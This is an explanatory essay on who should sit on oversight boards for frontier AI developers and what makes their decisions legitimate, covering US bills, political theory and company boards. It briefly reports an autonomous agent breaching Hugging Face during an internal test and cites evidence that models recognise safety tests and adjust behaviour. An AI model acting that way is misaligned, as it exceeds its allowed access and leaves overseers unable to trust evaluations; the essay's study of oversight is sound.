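# Expert oversight boards for AI developers: who should sit on them and what makes them legitimate

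## Statutory oversight boards and the AI developers they would supervise

A statutory board is a group of people, established by legislation, that decides by vote under the powers the legislation gives it. Legislatures have often set up such boards where a technical judgment affects the public. In the United States, for example, five commissioners oversee the licensing of nuclear reactors. Congress has created no such board for artificial intelligence (AI), but by December 2026 its members had proposed several bills that would let a public authority inspect the most advanced AI systems and stop their release. Any such law has to specify who within that authority makes the decisions.

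Statutory boards would supervise frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Because a law needs a more precise definition than "most capable", the *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The bill classes a developer as "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The official in charge may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a company that found a much cheaper way to train an equally capable model could fall outside the law.

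The argument for outside oversight starts with a conflict of interest, because a developer that tests its own model also earns money by releasing it. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares developers to banks and manufacturers, which routinely rely on independent testing because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. The models are also becoming harder to check. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, said it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do. There has also been at least one serious accident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face,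 a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test.

Some doubt that a public authority should step in. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", AP reported, and the National Law Review points out that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, so detailed rules could soon be obsolete. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that officials with wide and unwritten powers could punish a company for models they consider "too woke" or biased. This last objection applies more to discretion without a statute than to oversight itself, and one possible answer is a board whose powers are defined by statute.

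### What a statutory board is not

An agency with a single head may have a staff as large and expert as any board's, but one official makes the ruling and resolves any staff disagreement internally. When board members disagree, their vote shows it, and those in the minority often write a dissent.

The FRONTIER Act provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks. The panels advise the official who grants and revokes private inspectors' licenses, but they don't make decisions themselves.

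Those inspectors are a separate kind of body, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. They are private organizations, licensed by the government, that assess whether a very large developer's arrangements for managing catastrophic risk are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, defends the design because it uses the expertise and capacity of the industry's specialists and the competition between them, while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. For a separate yearly audit, which checks whether a developer has kept to its own published framework, the U.S. House of Representatives text lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. It forbids either to hold a financial interest in the other, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year still has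 an incentive to be lenient.

In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House under which their own independent directors are to review the reports of internal and external auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and aim to hold a first committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord has no legal force and puts no agency in charge of compliance. A committee of directors can hold back its own company's model but not a competitor's, and a standards body run by the industry has only the authority its members choose to give it.

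### Powers, from advice to a veto

The weakest boards can only advise. The developer or the government is free to ignore that advice, so a board's influence depends on its reputation and on whether it is allowed to publish.

The power to demand information would give an oversight board evidence to review. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days. Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the federal government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Reporting has limits because developers cannot report what they fail to notice.

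Inspection deals with part of that problem, because the board's own staff can run tests and look at records. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares three federal bills, describes the furthest-reaching version. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally.

Setting standards is a different power because it binds every developer in advance. Much depends on what the standards apply to. FRONTIER's July text requires an official to issue minimum requirements for the risk framework that each large developer must write and publish, so the requirements apply to a document and the procedures in it. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards that the models themselves must meet.

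The proposals differ in what they would license. FRONTIER would license the private verifiers. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would license the companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and both would have to seek reapproval every ten years. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license models, requiring approval before each release. A regulator that licenses only verifiers or companies may never rule on a particular model.

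The strongest power is to block the release of a particular model even though its developer has followed every general rule. This power resembles licensing, but the two can differ when a board's vote is tied, for example because one member is ill or has a conflict of interest. A tie keeps the model off the market if the law requires majority approval, but allows its release if the law only lets a majority block it.

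A board that could only veto releases would have had nothing to rule on in the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. To cover such cases, a board would also need the power to inspect or to approve internal use.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no single, comprehensive federal law on AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). Some states have passed AI laws of their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). Publication, reporting and audit requirements all leave the company to decide whether to release a model.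 Ziosi nonetheless argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements its law will matter well beyond the state. California legislators also proposed a Board of Frontier Models.

At the federal level, the main instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered, after consulting several other officials. That determination is based on tests of cyber capabilities, so a worrying result in biology would not by itself bring a model under the order. The order also states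 that its section on frontier models authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Practice seems to have moved away from that text. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system, with open questions about which models it covered. The Cato Institute says the executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute behind it and without publishing its reasons. If that is right, neither a developer that is refused nor a citizen who objects to an approval has a published rule to appeal to.

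The three main bills would give this oversight a basis in law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who decides, to the extent that their texts and summaries specify it.

FRONTIER puts one official in charge of each step. The July text creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, to write the rules and license the verifiers. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill without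 the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote it with her. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists changes concerning state law, incident reporting and AI systems that help build their successors, but none that would replace the single official with a board.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, also relies on one person, the Commerce Secretary, who could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

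MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, has the fullest licensing scheme of the three, but it is less clear who would run it. Hashim and colleagues place the scheme under the new Commerce regulator and don't say whether that regulator would have one head or several voting members. Outside this group, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, which is also headed by a single secretary.

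Where the decision-maker is known, the proposals before Congress give the decision to an official or a department under one, so a statutory board would be a departure from them. The drafters' preference for an official makes good sense in emergencies, when an order may have to go out within hours. The preference is less obviously right for an ordinary release decision, which comes after weeks of testing and can wait for nine board members to read the file.

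None of these bills is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and AP noted that Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry.

### The comparison with aviation

Some of the pressure for a regulator comes from the developers. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for an agency modeled on aviation regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an airliner before passengers may fly in it, inspects the manufacturer, and can ground a type of aircraft already in service. Its powers therefore cover nearly the whole range from inspection to a veto. Amodei's later outline for legislation similarly includes independent testing, government authority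 to block models judged unsafe, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Anthropic has an interest in what the rules say, and its proposals have not all been equally strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers much weaker than FRONTIER. Second, aviation offers little support for a board with the final say. A single administrator heads the FAA, which may decline the recommendations that the five-member National Transportation Safety Board makes after investigating accidents. Aviation regulators can also draw on decades of crashes and near misses when they decide what a safe design is, while a regulator of frontier AI would often have to rule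 on a danger that has not yet occurred, using tests whose meaning specialists dispute.

### Nine members and one disputed test

In a hypothetical case, Congress has created a nine-member board to decide whether AI models may be deployed, delayed or blocked, and a developer wants to release a new model. To test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators gave two groups of volunteers with some biology training a set of harmless laboratory-planning problems that resembled the difficult steps. The group with the model did better than the group with only the internet. The developer replies that the groups were small, that the difference may be due to chance, and that the version tested lacked the safeguards customers will get. The evaluators answer that the volunteers had a few days while a determined group would have months, and that people have found ways around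 safeguards before. The board must vote even though the results are compatible with both accounts.

A biologist on the board can judge whether a test of the model was well designed, but biology can't determine how much risk of an epidemic is worth accepting for the sake of a useful model. It is unclear why the biologist's answer to that question should count for more than anyone else's. It is also unclear whether nine specialists would read the evidence better than one, or only share the same blind spots. Someone has to choose the nine and decide what they must learn before they sit. The act may specify how much help with a weapon is too much, or leave the board to decide. The president may want the model released before a rival country's, and some members may have worked for the developer or hope to. If the vote is five to four, the developer or a frightened public will ask why five unelected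 people should settle the matter, and whether the board had to hear from the developer or the public first.

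## What makes a board's decisions legitimate

A board is legitimate if it has a right to decide and others have reason to accept its decisions as binding, even when they think those decisions are wrong. A developer that loses a five-to-four decision may challenge the board's right to make it. The board cannot answer that challenge by showing that the majority judged the danger correctly, that most voters trust the board, or that a court found nothing wrong with the procedure.

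### The right to decide and the belief in it

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule. They may accept a ruler because the arrangement is old, because they have faith in the person, or because they trust the legality of the rules. Philosophers more often mean the right itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), and distinguish a body that people merely obey from one entitled to obedience. Surveys can measure only the belief, which is called perceived legitimacy.

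People can believe an institution is legitimate even when its right to govern is doubtful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legality alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even the censorship of online speech. Belief can also collapse within a few years. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that average trust in the European Union (EU) fell from 57 to 33 percent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, while distrust rose from 32 to 57 percent. Those figures are good evidence of a political crisis, but they can't show whether the EU had less right to govern in 2012 than in 2007. Similarly, polls on whom people trust to oversee AI can't show who has the right to oversee it.

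The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two, arguing that power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. Suppose the public trusts the nine members without knowing that three of them own shares in the developer. Despite this trust, the board fails Beetham's test, because those shareholdings conflict with the public's own beliefs about what a fair board should be.

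Legality is also separate from legitimacy. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret and the court could not verify it. The practice was lawful, with restrictions, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates its legitimacy as "strained", partly because the reasons were inaccessible. Conversely, a court might annul a release decision because the board published a notice one day late, even if everyone affected had agreed to let the board decide.

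A ruling can also be correct without being legitimate. If five members take a bribe to approve a model that turns out to be harmless, their ruling is correct, but they had no right to impose it. A board that did everything properly may also approve a model that later helps someone make a weapon. That decision was a mistake, but it was binding when the board made it. A developer that proves a ruling is mistaken therefore has grounds to appeal it, but not to ignore it.

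### Authorisation by the people governed

The oldest modern account of legitimacy bases it on consent. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Few citizens have ever given such consent, and David Hume objected that most states began in violence. Some of Locke's followers reply that living in a country counts as tacit consent. Other philosophers, following Rousseau, instead base legitimacy on a decision process in which everyone can take part as an equal.

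Voters authorise a statutory board indirectly, by electing a legislature that delegates a defined part of its power to the board. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works because the legislature can monitor the body, assess its performance and revoke the grant. On this account, the narrow vote in the biological-weapons case is no defect, provided that the act lets a majority decide. The political scientist Scharpf (1998) writes that decisions among people whose interests conflict can be justified by the widest possible agreement or by the preference of a majority. Congress could have leaned toward wide agreement by requiring, for example, seven votes out of nine.

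An epidemic would cross borders, though, so people who cannot vote for Congress would bear part of the risk of a release. Even a perfect chain of authorisation from American voters to the nine members would give those people no say.

### Reasons that all reasonable citizens can endorse

The American political philosopher John Rawls began from the fact that citizens coerce one another through the state. He held that political power is legitimate only when it is used in accordance with a constitution, written or unwritten, whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse "in the light of their common human reason". He therefore thought officials should justify their use of power on the most basic matters by political values that others can share, rather than by religious or philosophical doctrines that others may reasonably reject.

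Rawls applied this to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, so it doesn't follow that every citizen must endorse every release decision. On one reading, they need only be able to endorse the procedure. A stricter reading would extend the test to the board's reasons. For example, the majority might write that the groups of volunteers were too small to rule out chance, but that wrongly releasing the model would do far more harm than a few months' delay. Someone with no training in statistics can follow and dispute that argument, but couldn't assess a statement that "our specialists were concerned." Some of the evidence would have to stay secret because a full account of the test could help an attacker, but the board could still publish the standard of risk it applied.

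Critics object that people disagree too deeply for shared reasons to justify much. Unless the theory counts only a narrow group as "reasonable", they argue, it can justify very few uses of state power. Gerald Gaus and others therefore accept convergence, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. A biologist worried about misuse and a rival developer worried about the industry's reputation could both accept a delay. Convergence is easier to reach than consensus, but it may still be unachievable on a question that divides a board five to four.

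### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, concedes that many readers found his answer implausible and too thin. The idea is that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people it directs, by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

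- **Normal justification.** The subject would conform better to the reasons that already apply to it by trying to follow the authority than by relying on its own judgment.
- **Independence.** On the matter in question, it is more important to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.
- **Dependence.** The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects.

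The developer has a strong reason not to help anyone start an epidemic, and it has reasons to offer customers a useful product. The board has no sales to lose and may have seen similar tests from other companies, so it could well weigh these reasons better than the developer. The independence condition seems easy to meet, since a company's interest in making its own decisions matters little compared with a risk of mass death. The dependence condition would not be met if members blocked the model to please a competitor, even if blocking it were the right decision.

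When all three conditions hold, the board's ruling replaces some of the developer's own reasons. The developer should not weigh the ruling against expected revenue, because it would then be relying again on the judgment that the board was supposed to improve on.

Raz's test compares the board with each developer separately, so the same board might have authority over a careless developer but none over a developer with better biologists and no commercial bias. A statute could hardly exempt developers that judge better than the board, because every developer would claim to qualify.

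Raz later added that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby asks whether subjects must also reliably believe that the authority meets the conditions for legitimacy, and finds support for both answers in Raz's work. If that belief is required, subjects still use their own judgment when they obey, but a developer that sincerely thinks the board incompetent may not be bound. If it isn't required, the board can bind such a developer, but Raz can no longer claim that authority leaves people's self-reliance intact. A new board would struggle to meet even the weaker requirement that its legitimacy be knowable, since it would have no past rulings for anyone to check.

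Other critics reject the basis of this approach. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that better compliance gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A chemist who knows more about solvents than a factory owner is worth listening to, but that knowledge does not entitle the chemist to give the owner orders. David Estlund calls the step from expert to boss a fallacy, and epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, depends on the same disputed step. Raz replied that the objection shows only that knowledge is insufficient for political authority, not that it is unnecessary. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. Darwall's objection is hardest to answer when a board decides how much risk to accept, because the board's biologist has no special knowledge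 of that question.

### Input, output and process

Political scientists who study the EU divide legitimacy differently. Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems effectively. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) added process legitimacy, which she called throughput. It depends on whether decision-making is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation.

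Schmidt observed that in the EU, input comes largely from national politics, while the European institutions supply most of the process and output. Similarly, a statutory board's input would come through elections to Congress, and the board would have to earn the rest by how it worked and what it achieved. Schmidt argued that input, process and output can reinforce one another. In the biological-weapons case, a hearing might reveal a flaw in the test and so improve the ruling, although a long hearing would also delay a useful model.

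Scholars have defined accountability more exactly than any other part of process. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* treats it as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. First the actor tells the forum what it did, then the forum can question the actor and debate the account, and finally the forum can pass judgment, after which the actor may face consequences. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be formal penalties, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

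The nine members would therefore be accountable if they had to send their record to a congressional committee, answer its questions, and face the possibility that Congress would narrow their powers. A court that could annul the ruling would be another forum. Publishing a ruling isn't enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting the public before the vote doesn't count either, because Bovens uses "accountability" only for answering for a decision afterward. The developer is accountable to the board, which can question it about the test and keep its model off the market.

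### A correct ruling that nobody authorised

Suppose Congress never passed the act, and a presidential adviser invited the same nine specialists by letter instead. They order the developer to hold back the model, and a larger test later confirms that the model gives substantial help with a weapon.

Under a consent theory, the order had no authority, no matter how good the advice was. Rawls's principle gives the same result if the constitution doesn't allow such an order. Raz's conditions might be met, provided the specialists were likely to judge better than the developer and the developer could know this. A single correct ruling is weak evidence that the specialists were better judges, since five people guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time. In Scharpf's terms, the output was good but the input was missing, and his distinction includes no rule for weighing one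 against the other.

If a properly authorised board follows a fair process but wrongly approves the model, its approval is still binding. Raz could agree, as long as the board was generally the better judge. Only someone who judged legitimacy by the result of each decision would have to say that the board had no right to make this one, and on that view nobody could know whether a ruling was binding until its effects were known.

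The practical disagreement is about whether reliable expertise can substitute for authorisation. Legislators who create a board by statute don't have to settle this, because they can authorise the board and then choose members who are likely to judge well. The question arises again when the board exceeds its statutory powers in an emergency and justifies doing so by citing its members' expertise.

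### Six existing arrangements compared

In April 2026 Rost applied several of these ideas to AI governance as it then existed, asking the same six questions about six arrangements:

- **Legitimacy:** does the arrangement give public justifications that those subject to it could reasonably accept?
- **Accountability:** do Bovens's three conditions operate, with an independent forum and real enforcement?
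- **Corrigibility:** can outsiders correct, constrain or halt the AI system?
- **Non-domination:** can the people affected effectively contest decisions?
- **Subsidiarity:** does authority sit at the level where it can work effectively?
- **Resilience:** can the arrangement withstand stress without depending on a single point of failure?

Rost graded each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. "Strained" means the arrangement only partly meets the requirement and needs reform to do better.

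| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in U.S. courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
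| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The FDA did best, with one weak rating. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. The UK institute, which a minister created without legislation, tests frontier models but has no power to demand access to a model or block its release. None of the six is a multi-member board under a national statute, but the contrast between the FDA and the UK institute suggests that statutory powers help.

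Rost also concludes that legitimacy and non-domination are strained more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. Rost suggests this is because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system, whereas people need some understanding to accept or contest a decision about it. The ratings support this conclusion only weakly. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and corrigibility in three, so changing one rating could remove the difference. The difference is larger for non-domination, which is strained or failing in five cases.

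Disclosure can remove secrecy about a simple program like COMPAS, but Rost cites evidence that frontier models recognise safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80 percent and adjust their behavior. If the volunteers with the model in the disputed test had done no better than the others, the board could not have ruled out that the model had performed below its ability, even with access to every record. Bovens's first stage, information, would then be incomplete for the board and for any committee that reviewed its work.

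The study has serious limits, most of which Rost acknowledges. One person developed the framework, chose the cases and assigned all 36 ratings, and no independent raters have checked them. Rost marks three ratings as borderline and accepts that others are debatable, including the FDA's "strong" rating for accountability. The most capable systems also fall under the weakest institutions, so six cases can't separate the effect of capable AI from the effect of poor institutional design. Rost therefore offers the patterns as hypotheses.

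### How law can win acceptance

Abiri's July 2026 article is about whether the public recognizes a decision-maker's right to decide. Abiri begins by arguing that an AI system could be safe and behave exactly as intended, yet still provoke resistance if people saw no good reason why its makers should govern them. Similarly, social media gave far more people the means to publish, but the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech.

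Abiri argues that law can help in two ways. "Thin" legality means public, stable rules that professionals apply consistently, which signals that power is not arbitrary. "Thick" legality adds rules that a political community has made for itself, with reasons it can understand and ways to object. Abiri thinks thin legality is useful but fragile, especially in democracies. In the Chinese study, it had a smaller effect than signs of fair treatment, such as neutrality, respect and a chance to be heard. Companies and agencies can also adopt the outward forms of legality without changing what they do, which Abiri calls legitimacy-washing.

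Three principles follow. Integration means making the rules in institutions people already recognise as authoritative, such as a legislature. Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms people know how to use, with plain-language rulebooks and a record of changes. Contestation means a "credible second look", with published deadlines, an impartial reviewer who can see the full record, and remedies that can change the outcome.

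Abiri explains persuasively why a good safety record might not be enough, but the evidence comes from social media, government agencies and general research on procedure. Abiri presents no survey of how people would respond to an AI board. Because legitimacy here means recognition, a board could follow much of this advice and win more trust than it deserved. The requirement that review be able to change outcomes offers some protection against that.

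It is also harder for the nine-member board to let the public contest its decisions than to let the developer do so. A developer that is denied approval can appeal while its model stays on its own servers, but a citizen who objects to an approval needs it reviewed before the release, because no reviewer can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

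## Boards set up by companies and by the industry

A company can create an oversight board without waiting for a legislature. It writes a charter, finds members and promises to obey some or all of their rulings. The board has only the authority that the company promises it, and it has none over competitors that have promised nothing. The best-known example, Meta's Oversight Board, rules on social media posts rather than AI models, but two of its members now recommend its design to AI companies.

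### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over users' personal data and hate speech on its platforms. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company accepted that executives shouldn't make such consequential decisions about content on their own. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals can ask the Board to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can also refer cases.

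Facebook picked the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs, who then worked with the company to select 16 more members, according to its *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020). The Board now selects new members itself. Under its June 2025 bylaws, a committee of members interviews candidates, some of them recommended by the public, and the full Board votes on each one. Candidates who win a majority then go to the managers of the separate company that runs the Board's administration for formal appointment. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total, and the membership must cover seven regions of the world.

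Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust. Lawfare's *General Documents* records that Facebook put in $130 million for the first six years and selected the six individual trustees. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to commit more. It has agreed to fund the Board through 2028, with $13 million according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, though Social Media Today noted that the renewal "wasn't a given".

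Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. The Board also makes recommendations about Meta's general rules and how it enforces them. Meta must respond to these publicly but doesn't have to follow them. By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions. In September, for example, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video of a British local politician, which contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). In 2021, its first year of rulings, it overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases, according to its annual report for that year. That rate doesn't measure how often Meta gets things wrong, because the Board picks a few difficult cases from a very large number of appeals.

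Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board's five-year review states that Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300, but the share that Meta adopted because the Board asked is probably lower. The Board's annual report for 2024 reached almost the same figure, 74 percent of 317, by including recommendations still in progress and those that Meta described as work it was already doing. An older count on the Board's website, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), included only recommendations implemented or in progress and came to 60 percent of about 250.

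The Board also depends on Meta for evidence. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board*, an early critique, pointed out that the company could decide whether to provide any further information the Board requested about a case. In its five-year review, the Board conceded that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

An episode in October 2026 showed that the Board can do little about a mistake in progress. Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a movement opposed to some of President Trump's policies, on a weekend when the movement had planned protests across the United States. Meta blamed an automated error and apologized. After the weekend, the Board publicly criticized the company and said it was unclear why Meta's election safeguards hadn't resolved the problem much faster, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing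 content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

### What two members would have AI companies copy

Even so, Board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos think AI companies should learn from it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they recommend an independent body that makes specific decisions and publishes its reasons. It would control its own membership, draw members from around the world and have funding that the company couldn't withdraw. The company would have to obey some decisions and respond publicly to the rest. The body would also need standards that the company couldn't change for convenience. Meta's Board, for example, relies partly on international human rights law.

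Yoshino and Lemos belong to the body whose design they recommend, although they call it a work in progress and "far from perfect". More seriously, the Board's binding rulings cost Meta very little, because each one only restores or removes a post. An order to hold back a new model could cost an AI developer months of revenue, so Meta's record of obeying the Board is weak evidence that a developer would obey such an order from a similar body.

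Choosing standards is also harder for AI. Human rights law has detailed rules on when a government may restrict speech, but no threshold for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. A company would have to write that threshold itself or adopt someone else's. The Board hoped that other social media platforms would set up something similar, but after five years none had.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee

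Two AI developers have built oversight into their corporate structure. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors to the company's board, and the directors they have chosen now form a majority. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative", but in July 2026 they objected that its governing agreement was not public, that trustees served only one-year terms, and that shareholders could still override the trust through powers few people understood.

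Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public clarified the arrangement. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that trustees may not directly hold company stock and that the trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors.

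The trust's main power is to choose the directors who oversee management, so it wouldn't vote on the model in the biological-weapons case. The trustees could replace directors they thought had been reckless, but probably only after the model had been released to customers.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is closer to a board that makes release decisions. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that kept the committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The terms also allowed the committee to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Kolter was to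 sit on the foundation's board but not the company's.

On paper, this is the power a statutory board would need in a disputed case. The attorneys general's involvement also makes it harder for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly. But the committee consists of the foundation's own directors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets members of the public bring cases, as Meta lets its users do.

### Google's council and the choice of members

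On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year and advise on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on April 4, before anyone could test how it worked.

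Because the council had no power to block anything, the dispute was entirely about who deserved a seat. Google had chosen the members, so employees who objected to James were also objecting to Google's judgment, and they had reason to think that pressuring their employer would work. A legislature's nominees can be just as divisive, but a statute specifies who appoints them, and opponents who lose an argument over one nominee still have to deal with the board.

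Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, tried to help companies avoid such failures. They set out five choices that a company has to make:

- **Responsibilities:** whether the board advises directors, for example, or oversees the release of models.
- **Legal structure:** whether it sits inside the company or in a separate body such as a trust.
- **Membership:** who sits on it and how they are selected.
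- **Decisions:** how it reaches them, and whether they bind the company.
- **Resources:** how much money, staff and information it gets.

The framework describes options and their effects rather than a single best design. It is useful for comparing boards because it distinguishes a board with good members but no power from one with power but no information. However, it leaves all five choices to the company, which could change them once the board became inconvenient.

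### From Hassabis's proposal to a standards authority

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for the whole industry rather than a single developer. In *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) describes a U.S.-led organization, funded by the developers, that would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

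Hassabis's template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is private and the industry funds it, but its board must have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms so that the largest can't fill them all.

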